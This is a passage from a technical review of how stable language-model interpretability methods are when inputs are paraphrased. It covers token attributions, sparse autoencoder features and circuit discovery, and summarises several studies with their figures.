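
$A_i = (x_i - x_{0,i}) \displaystyle\int_0^1 \dfrac{\partial f(x_0 + \alpha(x - x_0))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$

A token's score is the sum of $A_i$ over the numbers in its vector. In theory the scores of all the tokens add up to $f(x) - f(x_0)$, a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with a limited number of steps. (Researchers also use this method to score connections inside a model when they look for circuits.)

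### What a replaced or split word does to the scores

Suppose the reviewer had written "lovely" instead of "wonderful". The model now gives the full sentence a probability of 0.96, and 0.91 without "superb". Removing "lovely" leaves the same text as removing "wonderful" from the original, so the probability is again 0.93. Occlusion therefore scores "superb" at 0.05 and "lovely" at 0.03, and the highlight moves to "superb" even though the model's confidence in the full sentence changed by only 0.01. This is not necessarily a fault, because "lovely" is weaker praise than "wonderful" and "superb" may now contribute more to the prediction. But when two words have nearly equal scores, very small changes in the model's output determine which scores higher.

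Typos and extra spaces can change how a text splits into tokens. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates meaning-preserving edits, gives one example in which extra spaces turn 7 tokens into 9, and another in which a different edit changes the model's answer while the count stays at 20. An occlusion tool that deletes tokens instead of words scores fragments when a word is split. For example, deleting "neg" from the misspelling "youneg" leaves a different word, "you", instead of a gap.

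With Shapley-style scores, splitting a misspelled word into tokens can also lower its score. Suppose that either of two words is enough to make the model output "positive", so each scores 1/2. A typo then splits one of them into two fragments, which have the word's effect only when both are present. The three tokens can be revealed in six orders, and revealing the intact word changes the output to "positive" in four of them. Its score therefore rises to 2/3, while each fragment gets 1/6. The usual remedy for split words is to add the fragments' scores, but that gives only 1/3, whereas masking whole words would recover the original 1/2.

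In integrated gradients, replacing a word changes its vector, which changes the end of the path and every point leading to it. The gradients for unchanged words can therefore change too. The points along the path are also blends of zeros and real word vectors, unlike any input the model was trained on.

Mixture-of-experts models add a further complication, because a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks and its choices can switch abruptly along the path. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much of the output change the scores failed to account for in one such model, OLMoE-1B-7B. The median gap over 60 questions was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Fixing the router's choices reduced it to 17% with 200 steps. Despite the gap, the scores were still of some use, since their ranking beat random rankings in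 91% of deletion tests. But anyone comparing two wordings of a prompt should first check that the scores don't depend heavily on the number of steps.

### Experiments with noisy text

*Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, by Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), gives an early indication that ordinary noise does less harm than artificial noise. They trained five language models, each with fewer than a billion parameters, to classify sentiment or hate speech, then added seven kinds of noise and compared four gradient-based explanation methods. Synonyms and neighbouring-key typos had small effects on accuracy and on the explanations' agreement with human annotators, while replacing words with a mask token had the largest. Integrated gradients was the most stable method in three models, but not in GPT-2 or OPT, the two that generate text.

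Edits that disturbed the explanations also tended to lower accuracy, so Marjanović and colleagues suggest that an unstable explanation can be a warning about the model. Their results for synonyms are hard to interpret because only 16% to 18% of the words in the two sentiment datasets had a usable replacement, and their example replaces "artful" with "disingenous" [sic], which is negative.

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, from business-software company Workday, extended the question to larger models. The researchers compared two encoders, which read a text in both directions and pass the result to a classifier, with four decoders, which read from left to right and predict the next token, as chatbots do. They used 200 texts from each of three collections: single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), news stories (AG News) and whole film reviews (IMDB).

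The researchers edited the texts in six ways. They swapped neighbouring characters, deleted characters, replaced words with synonyms, deleted words, shuffled nearby words, or translated the whole text into German and back. They applied each edit at three strengths, which produced 18 versions of each text and 64,800 cases across the six models. For every case, they ran occlusion on the original and edited texts and recorded whether the top word changed. The table shows the flip rates.

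| Model | Parameters | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | Average | Average when the label stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (encoder) | 110 million | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 | 0.471 |
| RoBERTa (encoder) | 125 million | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| Qwen 7B (decoder) | 7 billion | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 0.125 |
| Llama 8B (decoder) | 8 billion | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 | 0.133 |
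| Qwen 14B (decoder) | 14 billion | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| Llama 70B (decoder) | 70 billion | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.075 |

The top word changed in 47.0% of cases for the encoders and 12.5% for the decoders. Among the decoders, the rate fell by 44% from the two smallest models to the largest. The encoders' labels almost never changed, so flipped answers cannot explain their result. The instability also appeared with LIME, whose top word changed in 74% of a subset of 180 BERT cases, compared with 59% for occlusion. The researchers say the problem also arose in Workday's own screening of personnel and finance records, where auditors objected that correcting a typo changed the stated reason for a risk flag.

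The decoders' advantage may come from their size rather than their architecture. The smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as the larger encoder, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects.

### Whether the edits preserved the meaning

Most of the difference between encoders and decoders comes from edits that damage the text. The study does not report separate flip rates for typos, so the estimates in this table assume the averages weight all six operations equally.

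| Edit | Encoders | Decoders | Does it preserve meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 0.834 | 0.198 | Often not |
| Shuffling nearby words | 0.692 | 0.221 | Not reliably |
| Swapping or deleting characters | about 0.6 | about 0.15 | Usually, if the typos are few |
| Synonyms and back-translation | 0.027 to 0.030 | 0.021 to 0.022 | Usually |

Random deletion can remove a "not", and the only safeguard was that at least one content word had to remain. Shuffling can turn "the acting, not the plot, is good" into "the plot, not the acting, is good". Because such edits change the meaning of the sentence, a highlight that moves afterward may be correct.

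Deletion also forces some flips, because the program sometimes deletes the top word and another word has to replace it. This happens nearly 12% of the time on average across the 5%, 10% and 20% deletion settings, which could account for more than half of the decoders' flip rate under deletion. The heaviest typo setting is also unrealistic, because altering 20% of characters would put an error in about two-thirds of five-letter words.

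For edits that usually preserve meaning, the top word changed only 2% to 3% of the time in both families. This encouraging result is the most relevant one for ordinary rewording. But the rate is surprisingly low for back-translation, which can rewrite a whole review, and the study does not report how much the translations differed from the originals.

The comparison between the families is less certain for two reasons. RoBERTa kept the same label in every case, to three decimal places, despite the deletions and typos. If its output barely depended on the text, occlusion would be ranking tiny differences, and the top word would be close to arbitrary. The paper gives no accuracy figures that would rule this out. In the decoders, overconfidence could instead make explanations look stable, because the tool breaks ties by choosing the leftmost word. If a model's probability stayed at 1.00 whichever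 word was missing, the first word would rank highest before and after the edit, and the explanation would look perfectly stable. Reporting the size of the top scores would show whether either problem occurred.

There is less evidence about Shapley-style scores. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced words with synonyms at a 20% rate and found that the average similarity of BERT's SHAP explanations on SST-2 fell from 0.110 to 0.095. They compared explanations of different reviews with the same label, rather than explanations of a review and its own paraphrase. The similarity was close to zero even before the edits, so the fall is weak evidence about stability.

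### Finding the evidence in unsafe conversations

In a long conversation, an attribution tool has to find the relevant turns as well as the relevant words. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, studied conversations in which a chatbot ended up helping with a harmful request, and tried to identify the user's turns and phrases that had led to it. Their tool, MTAG-Probe, is a separate model trained to predict them. They made its training labels with a method much like occlusion, replacing a turn or phrase with neutral words and rerunning the conversation. They counted the original text as evidence if a judge model's unsafe score fell by at least 0.25.

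The researchers then paraphrased every user turn in the test conversations, left the chatbot's replies alone, and ran the tool again. They scored it with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of highlighted items that are evidence) and recall $R$ (the share of the evidence that the tool highlights):

$F_1 = \dfrac{2PR}{P + R}$

| Measure | Original | Paraphrased | Change, with 95% interval |
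|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for turns | 61.9 | 46.9 | −15.0 (−21.5 to −8.9) |
| F1 for phrases ("spans") | 91.4 | 88.0 | −3.4 (−6.7 to 0.0) |

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that choosing between turns is more sensitive to wording than finding the right phrase within a turn. In another experiment that supports this, they removed the part of the network that compares turns with one another. F1 for turns fell from 61.9 to 50.6, while F1 for spans rose slightly. So the turn scores depend on relationships across the conversation, and rewording all the turns at once can disturb many of those relationships.

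The way the two scores are calculated probably exaggerates the difference. A turn counts as evidence if its score is above 0.5, so a small change in that score can change how the whole turn is classified. Span F1 counts characters, most of which are evidence (82.4% in a subset used for another comparison). At that share, a tool that highlighted everything would get an F1 of about 90, so the span score of 88.0 after paraphrasing is weak evidence of precise highlighting.

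Some of the fall in turn F1 may also come from the labels. The researchers reused the labels from the original conversations without rerunning the paraphrased ones, so some labels might be wrong if rewording changed a request's effect on the chatbot. Comparing the tool's scores directly avoids this problem, and the scores were also considerably unstable, with a rank correlation of only 0.42 between turn scores before and after paraphrasing.

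MTAG-Probe does find text that matters. When the researchers deleted the 15% of user words that it ranked highest and regenerated the replies, 84% of the unsafe final replies became safe, compared with 50% after random deletions. An auditor could therefore trust it to find a way to prevent a particular failure, but should be more cautious about using it to blame one turn of the conversation rather than another. Integrated gradients did worse at finding the evidence. When applied to the chatbots themselves, it ranked characters hardly better than chance.

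### Which output the scores explain

A classifier gives one label, but a chatbot writes a reply token by token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Attributing "noir" to the French words "Le chien est" can be correct, because they make an adjective likely. Attributing it to the English word "black" can also be correct, because that word explains the meaning of "noir".

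Nguyen proposes that researchers publish an "attribution contract" with their scores. It would state which number they are explaining (such as a probability), what they hold fixed, which part of the output the scores cover, how the model generates text, and which tokens can receive credit. To show that these choices matter, Nguyen ran integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B's short answers to 120 factual questions. Tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the total attribution, the question received 25%, and formatting tokens received most of the rest. A reader might wrongly conclude from this that the question hardly mattered, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

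When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed and gave credit only to the prompt, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed too. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.63, and the average top-five overlap was 0.56. Explaining a token's probability instead of its log-probability changed the ranking more, with a correlation of 0.47, even though the two always rise and fall together. These results come from one attribution method and answers of at most 16 tokens, so the figures may not hold for longer replies.

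All this reordering happened without any edit to the prompt. If a stability test leaves these choices open, a change in what is being explained could be mistaken for a change in the explanation. Paraphrasing makes this more likely, because if the reply to the new wording begins differently, every later token is generated from a different input. One solution is to use a single reply and measure how each wording of the prompt affects its probability, although the model might never have written that reply to the new wording.

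### When words carry overlapping information

The two adjectives in "a superb and wonderful film" carry much of the same information, so there may be no firm answer to which one matters more. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a theorem about such cases. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ in a trained model $f$. They call a ranking of features

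- faithful to $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$;
- stable if it is the same for every model that the training process might produce, for instance from different random starting points;
- complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

The theorem assumes that training can produce a model $f$ in which $j$ matters more than $k$, and another model $f'$ in which $k$ matters more than $j$. A complete ranking has to place one above the other, say $j$ above $k$ for $f$. If the ranking is stable, it also places $j$ above $k$ for $f'$. But a ranking faithful to $f'$ has to place $k$ above $j$, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

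The proof assumes that two such models exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that overlapping information makes them inevitable, but this requires further assumptions, such as that training treats the two features alike, and they describe a step in the written argument as informal. They do have plenty of evidence from tabular data. In 52 of 77 public datasets, retraining a tree-based model changed the order of at least one pair of correlated features in more than 10% of runs.

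The evidence from language models is much more limited. Caraker and colleagues ranked the words in ten test sentences by how much attention they received in DistilBERT, a small encoder. When they created ten variants of the model by adding random noise to its attention weights, 88% of neighbouring pairs had flip rates above 10%. With five ordinary fine-tuning runs instead, the figure was 14.5%, and the rankings of whole sentences had an average correlation of 0.96. With only five models, a single disagreement exceeds the 10% threshold. Attention also differs from the SHAP scores used in their other experiments. They call these results preliminary and do not claim to have extended the theorem to language models.

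The theorem is also about retraining, not rewording. The same reasoning would apply if $f$ and $f'$ stood for one model reading two paraphrases. If "superb" mattered more in one and "wonderful" in the other, no fixed ranking could be faithful to both. But the proof doesn't imply that overlapping words must swap ranks when a user rewords a prompt, so only experiments can show how often they do.

The researchers propose giving up completeness and allowing ties. They average the scores of 25 or more retrained models, which is practical for small models but not for a large language model. A tool could still treat overlapping words as a group. For example, it might report that deleting "superb" and "wonderful" together lowers the probability by 0.42, which would still be useful if a paraphrase reversed their order.

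## Sparse autoencoder features under paraphrase

Comparing token attributions across paraphrases requires matching up the words, but an auditor can compare the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) directly. If a feature labelled "food" is active on "a cheap lunch", it should ideally also be active on "an inexpensive midday meal". In practice, many features switch off when the wording changes, and much of this comes from the rule that decides which features count as active.

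### How an SAE selects its active features

An SAE begins by scoring every feature in its dictionary. For an activation $h$, the scores are

$a = W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a table of learned weights with one row per feature, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a list of learned offsets. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets all the others to zero. If any of those $k$ scores are negative, it sets them to zero too. The features that still have a positive value, $z$, are the active ones. The SAE then rebuilds the activation from them:

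$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$

Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. The number $k$, which developers choose in advance, is the active budget.

Suppose $k = 3$ and the dictionary has only five features. A paraphrase of a film review raises the score of the "theatre" feature by 0.02 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

| Feature | Score on the original | Active? | Score on the paraphrase | Active? |
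|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.90 | Yes | 0.90 | Yes |
| praise | 0.74 | Yes | 0.74 | Yes |
| acting | 0.51 | Yes | 0.51 | No |
| theatre | 0.50 | No | 0.52 | Yes |
| music | 0.20 | No | 0.20 | No |

"Acting" has disappeared from the explanation although its score has not changed. The vector of scores has moved by only 1.4% of its length, a shift that a tiny change in the activation could cause. Yet the top-$k$ overlap between the two explanations is 2/3, and the Jaccard index is 1/2.

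In a JumpReLU SAE, a feature is active only when its score exceeds its own learned threshold, so a rise in one feature's score cannot switch off another feature. A feature just above its threshold can still switch off if its own score falls slightly.

### Measuring feature sensitivity

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at texts that activate it, so they don't see similar texts that fail to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) proposed a test for this. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activated a feature, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature.

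Most features responded well to new texts, but a clear label did not guarantee this. In an SAE with a million features, 1,347 of the tested features scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, and 82 of these responded to half or fewer of the new texts. The quality of the new texts does not explain the failures. Human raters found 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that activated it.

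Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, apply the idea to paraphrases. They define the sensitivity of feature $i$ as

$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x : A_i(x) = 1} \; \mathbb{P}_{x' \sim \text{Para}(x)} \left[ A_i(x') = 1 \right]$

where $A_i(x)$ is 1 if the feature is active on text $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $\text{Para}(x)$ is a collection of paraphrases of $x$. If a feature is active on 100 texts with three paraphrases each, and stays active on 240 of the 300 paraphrases, its sensitivity is 0.8.

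### Larger SAEs and larger active budgets

Developers build larger dictionaries to capture more specific features, and they often raise $k$ at the same time. Huang and colleagues tested how this affects sensitivity. They trained TopK SAEs on 10 million activations from layer 8 of GPT-2, then compared 148 pairs of texts and paraphrases. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked them by hand. For each text, they averaged the activations of all its tokens and ran the SAE on the average.

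They sorted features by how often they were active: rare (0.5% to 5% of activations), medium (5% to 50%) and common (at least 50%).

| SAE | Rare | Medium | Common | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 features, k = 32 | 0.650 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 1.672 |
| 12,288 features, k = 128 | 0.585 | 0.617 | 0.956 | 0.880 |

Medium features lost just as much sensitivity as rare ones (6.6 points, compared with 6.5), although Huang and colleagues describe the loss as a selective failure of rare features. The high scores of common features are unsurprising, because a feature active on half of all activations is likely to be active on almost any text. Only 24 features in the larger SAE were that common.

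The researchers excluded about 8,800 of the larger SAE's 11,892 working features because each was active on less than 0.5% of activations, which left too few cases to measure. The "rare" features in the study are therefore not the rarest in the dictionary. The study leaves open how stable most very specific features are, even though they are the main reason for building a large dictionary.

To separate the effect of dictionary size from that of $k$, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with all nine combinations of three sizes and three values of $k$, using three random starting points for each. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare features.

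| What varied | Values | Sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Active budget (k) | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Dictionary size | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Sensitivity fell by 14.8 points as $k$ rose from 32 to 128, but average sensitivity varied by no more than 2 points across the three dictionary sizes. Over the same range of $k$, the largest dictionary's reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89. A developer who chose among these SAEs by reconstruction error alone would therefore pick those with the least stable features.

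Tian and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. In their tests of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features but 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Among SAEs of the same size, sensitivity was slightly higher in those with more active features. Wider SAEs also did worse in a second collection of seven designs, including TopK.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were very infrequent or that failed on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 79% of the sample in the million-feature SAEs. They also looked for the feature on individual tokens, whereas Huang and colleagues averaged over the whole text. Averaging weakens a feature that responds to a single word, so features that are present throughout the text can rank above it. The experiment with nine combinations is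 good evidence that $k$ was the cause in Huang and colleagues' set-up, but it does not show that a smaller $k$ makes features more stable in general.

### Distance from the cutoff

In the example with five features, "acting" was vulnerable because its score was only 0.01 above that of "theatre". Huang and colleagues call this distance the active margin:

$m_i(h) = a_i(h) - a_{-i,(k)}(h)$

Here $a_i(h)$ is the feature's own score and $a_{-i,(k)}(h)$ is the $k$-th highest score among all the other features. "Acting" has a margin of 0.51 − 0.50 = 0.01, compared with 0.24 for "praise" and 0.40 for "film". A feature leaves the top $k$ when a paraphrase lowers its margin by more than the margin itself. If these changes follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

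$\Pr[\text{drop}] = \Phi\left( \dfrac{-m_i - \mu}{\sigma} \right)$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, "acting" would drop out on 42% of paraphrases and "praise" on fewer than one in a million.

A feature's margin on the original text, meaning its distance from the cutoff, predicted whether it would drop out under paraphrase with an AUROC of 0.728 in layer 8 and between 0.747 and 0.850 in six other layers. Across eight equal groups of cases sorted by margin, features dropped out in 94.1% of cases in the group nearest the cutoff, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest from it.

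These last figures probably exaggerate the relationship. They imply an AUROC of about 0.90, so they cannot describe the same cases as the AUROC of 0.728. The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs in the full collection. They therefore seem to include features that made the top 128 with a negative score and so were never active. The same problem affects some of the paper's examples, where the researchers warn that many features had negative scores to begin with. In one, a feature ranked 128th on "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language" fell to 155th when the paraphrase called BIGBANG "a musical group that surpasses language barriers".

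A JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B provides a cleaner check because every feature above its threshold is active. Features switched off under paraphrase in about 24% of 9,174 cases. The rate was 61.8% for the features nearest their thresholds and 1.5% for those farthest away.

The average margin fell in every group. If paraphrases had raised and lowered scores equally often, at most half of the features near a threshold would have switched off. A likely reason for the fall is regression to the mean. The test starts with features that are active on the original, and these include many whose scores happened to be high for that wording. Other features will have switched on with the paraphrase, as "theatre" did, but sensitivity doesn't measure this.

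### Training features to stay above the cutoff

Huang and colleagues used the margin to design a repair, which they call pairwise rank stabilization. During training, the SAE receives pairs of texts and paraphrases as well as ordinary activations. For every feature active on the original text $x$, a penalty applies if its score on the paraphrase $x'$ is not safely above those of the features just below the cutoff:

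$L_{\text{rank}} = \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{i \in S(x)} \left[ \gamma - \left( a_i(x') - B_R(x') \right) \right]_+$

$S(x)$ is the set of features active on the original, and $B_R(x')$ is a smoothed average of the $R$ scores just below the cutoff on the paraphrase. The brackets with a plus sign set negative values to zero, $\gamma$ is the required gap, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The chosen version used $R = 8$ and $\gamma = 0.01$. With $k = 128$, a feature therefore had to score at least 0.01 above the smoothed average for the features ranked 129th to 136th to avoid a penalty.

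The table compares this with other ways of training the larger SAE, using the same 148 pairs as before.

| Training method | Sensitivity of rare features | Reconstruction error | Share of features ever active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.585 | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Widen the gap at the cutoff on every input | 0.428 | 3.584 | 73.2% |
| Reward similar active sets for both wordings | 0.655 | 0.886 | 96.6% |
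| Rank stabilization | 0.707 | 0.888 | 96.7% |

Because the researchers had used these pairs to choose the settings, they repeated the comparison on 1,712 new ones. Rank stabilization raised sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555, and this gain of 8.83 points is the fairer estimate. The ordinary SAE scored 12 points lower on the new pairs than on the old, so the choice of test texts affected the score more than the growth of the SAE, which had lowered it by 6.5 points. A table in the appendix gives 0.454 for what appears to be the same SAE, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

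Part of the gain may come from features being active more often overall. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues measured how often rare features stayed active on a paraphrase of the same text and how often they were active on a paraphrase of a different text. Rank stabilization raised the first rate from 0.690 to 0.755 and the second from 0.452 to 0.507. The gap between the two rates, which shows whether features follow meaning, grew by only 0.01. However, the researchers report that few rare features became common.

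Tests on two newer models gave mixed results. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, increasing both the dictionary size and $k$ lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.987 to 0.929, and rank stabilization raised it to 0.946. In Gemma 2 9B, quadrupling the dictionary size while holding $k$ at 64 lowered sensitivity slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647, and rank stabilization did not help (0.639).

They suggest that Gemma's SAE needed less repair because its scores were less crowded around the cutoff. Gemma's scores ranked $k$ and $k+1$ were less than 0.01 apart on 18.6% of texts, compared with 74.4% for Qwen. But crowding does not explain how stable the features are to begin with, since Qwen had the most crowded cutoff yet by far the highest sensitivity. An auditor would have to measure sensitivity on the specific SAE instead of relying on figures from GPT-2.

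### What one synonym changes

Replacing even one word with a synonym changes a large part of the set of active features. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested five SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. They had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. They added "The previous sentence is about" after each text and read the features at the end of that phrase.

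On average, the original and edited texts shared between 66.2% and 73.4% of their most active features. Li and colleagues also measured how often the edits switched individual features on or off, and the rate was 0.0% in all five SAEs. Edits chosen to disrupt the features change them considerably more.

The two results are compatible because the individual features tested were extreme cases. For each text, the researchers tested whether the five features with the highest values would switch off and whether five with the lowest would switch on. Suppose 100 features are active and substituting a synonym replaces 30 of them, all close to the cutoff. The five strongest would remain active. The weakest features in the dictionary are far below the cutoff, and some may be "dead", meaning no input activates them. Huang and colleagues' finding that features far above the cutoff rarely drop out fits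 this explanation.

An auditor can therefore trust the few strongest features more than the full list. A feature's absence is weaker evidence. If "deception" is missing from the list, it may have missed the cutoff by 0.01, and it might have made the list if the input had been worded slightly differently. Checking the scores as well as the list would reveal such near misses.

### Added context and formatting

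Adding text in front of a prompt changes more features than editing a word inside it. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) ran 27 SAEs from eight models after making six kinds of change to 1,000 prompts such as "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater." They read the features at the last token of a phrase that stayed the same in every version.

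| Change | Example | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | "Olivia" instead of "Maya" | 0.776 |
| Punctuation | A comma after "tickets" | 0.692 |
| Instruction in front | "Restate and answer this same request:" | 0.394 |
| Irrelevant context | A sentence about an office window | 0.383 |
| Format label | "Prompt:" | 0.381 |
| Distracting context | An instruction to ignore a note about bicycles | 0.361 |

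Format labels and similar wrappers switched off an average of 48% of the originally active features, even though the request was the same. Word substitutions had the smallest effect, but they could change the meaning, as the example does, so they do not measure the effect of synonyms. The models process text from left to right, so any edit after the chosen phrase could not have affected its features. Such cases would make the effect of small edits look smaller than it is.

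Much of the change was systematic. For each prompt and type of change, Mei and Ma selected up to 20 features that changed a lot and nearly always in the same direction. On new variants, these features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random sets of features that had also changed. In the small model Pythia-70M, the response to irrelevant context came mostly from attention to the added text. Blocking that attention shrank the response to 5.5% of its original size, so in that case the SAE features reflected a real change in the model's activations.

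Such changes can affect safety tools that use SAE features as input. Mei and Ma trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts from the SAE features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC stayed above 0.90 under every type of change, but 4.2% to 9.5% of the classifiers' decisions changed. When they restored the selected features, usually about 20, to their original values in the classifier's input, 72% of the resulting errors disappeared. A developer could use the same procedure to find which features to distrust when the format varies.

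Adding relevant detail also switches off features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel" in the sentence "This is a …". Adding adjectives usually switched off between 20% and 60% of the features active on the noun, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The share rose with the number of adjectives.

When a TopK SAE is already using its full budget of active features, each new one has to replace another, so some loss is unavoidable. But Bolik and colleagues saw similar losses in SAEs without a fixed budget. In their main example, about 80% of the lost features that had been active in earlier layers had scores close to zero at the noun, and few were strongly negative. So most of these features fell below the threshold without being strongly suppressed.

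### Features that track wording

A feature that switches off under paraphrase may be working correctly. For example, a feature that responds to the word "lunch" should be inactive on "midday meal". Huang and colleagues accept that some rare features may track details of wording, but they did not separate these from features that track meaning, so part of the instability they measured may not be an error.

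There is good evidence that many sparse autoencoder (SAE) features respond to spelling and punctuation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points. Some features reappeared in nearly every SAE and others in almost none. Automatic descriptions of the features that almost never reappeared mentioned a "substring" in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for those that nearly always did. The study tested how features change when an SAE is retrained, and did not test paraphrased inputs.

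Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing these non-recurring features damaged the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing recurring ones, even when they removed four times as many non-recurring features to compensate for their lower frequency. An auditor could therefore miss some of them and still have most of the explanation.

But changes in wording cannot explain every case where a feature stops activating. The new texts in Tian and colleagues' test keep whatever the activating examples have in common, including any shared word. For example, the new texts for a feature that responds to "watermelon" also contain "watermelon". Some features with clear labels still failed the test.

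Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested features in Gemma 3 27B whose labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes", and that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Activity in both languages rules out a dependence on English spelling. These features were inactive on an English paraphrase in 7.3% to 14.8% of cases, depending on the layer. On Serbian translations, they were inactive in 21.0% to 30.1% of cases.

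Serbian has two alphabets, so Karne could also change the script without changing any words. In the deepest of the four layers, the features were inactive on 25.6% of cases in the Latin alphabet and 34.6% in Cyrillic. If the features depended only on meaning, they would have been inactive equally often in both. Karne suggests that the model saw less Cyrillic Serbian in training.

These rates may overstate how often a feature misses a sentence altogether, because Karne read the features only at the final token. A feature that was inactive there could have been active on an earlier word. A more general feature may also have been active instead.

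A label such as "harmful requests" does not show whether the feature tracks certain words or the idea behind them, and automatic labels also vary. A researcher could test this by rewording a request without changing its meaning, then using the same words in a request that means something else. A feature for requests to make poison should stay active if the user writes "toxic substance" instead, and switch off if the user asks how to treat poisoning. If the feature fails either test, a probe trained on the same activations may be a better detector, since it does not depend on the sparse autoencoder's cutoff.

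## Circuits: how they are found and how much they vary with the sample of prompts

A sparse autoencoder describes one activation at a time, whereas a circuit is a claim about how a model carries out a whole task. Researchers therefore identify a circuit from hundreds or thousands of prompts. A different sample of prompts for the same task can produce a different circuit, even without any rewording.

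### Finding a circuit for subject-verb agreement

An English verb has to agree with its subject even when another noun comes between them, so a language model should predict "are" instead of "is" after "The keys on the cabinet". *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) looked for the circuit behind this ability in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters).

The model is treated as a network whose nodes are the attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Each edge carries the output of one node to the input of a later one. Because every node adds its output to the residual stream, each node has an edge from every node before it, which gives GPT-2 small 32,491 edges.

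The researchers pair each clean prompt with a corrupted prompt, which has the same form but calls for a different answer. Here the corrupted prompt is "The key on the cabinet". They also need a number $M$ that measures the behaviour, such as the total probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs.

To find out whether an edge matters, researchers run the model on the corrupted prompt and store what the edge carries. They then run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite that one edge with the stored value. This is activation patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the causal effect of edge $e$ as

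$\left| M\left(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(e = e_{\text{corr}})\right) - M(x_{\text{clean}}) \right|$

where "do" means that the researcher sets the value by force. Suppose that the model normally gives plural verbs a probability of 0.70 and singular verbs 0.10, so $M$ is 0.60. If patching one edge changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.15, $M$ falls to 0.40 and the edge has an effect of 0.20.

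The researchers repeat this for many pairs of prompts and average each edge's scores. The simplest way to choose the circuit is to keep the edges with the highest averages, but Hanna and colleagues used a greedy search because it gave more faithful circuits. They then pruned every node left with no incoming or no outgoing edges, since such a node can't carry information from the prompt to the answer.

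The last step is to test the circuit. The researchers run the model on clean prompts with every edge outside the circuit set to its corrupted value, and calculate

$\text{faithfulness} = \dfrac{m - b'}{b - b'}$

where $m$ is the circuit's score, $b$ is the full model's score on clean prompts and $b'$ is its score on corrupted ones. If these are 0.49, 0.60 and −0.50, the faithfulness is 0.99/1.10, or 0.90. Hanna and colleagues wanted circuits that contained 1% to 2% of the edges and recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

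### Estimating the effects with gradients

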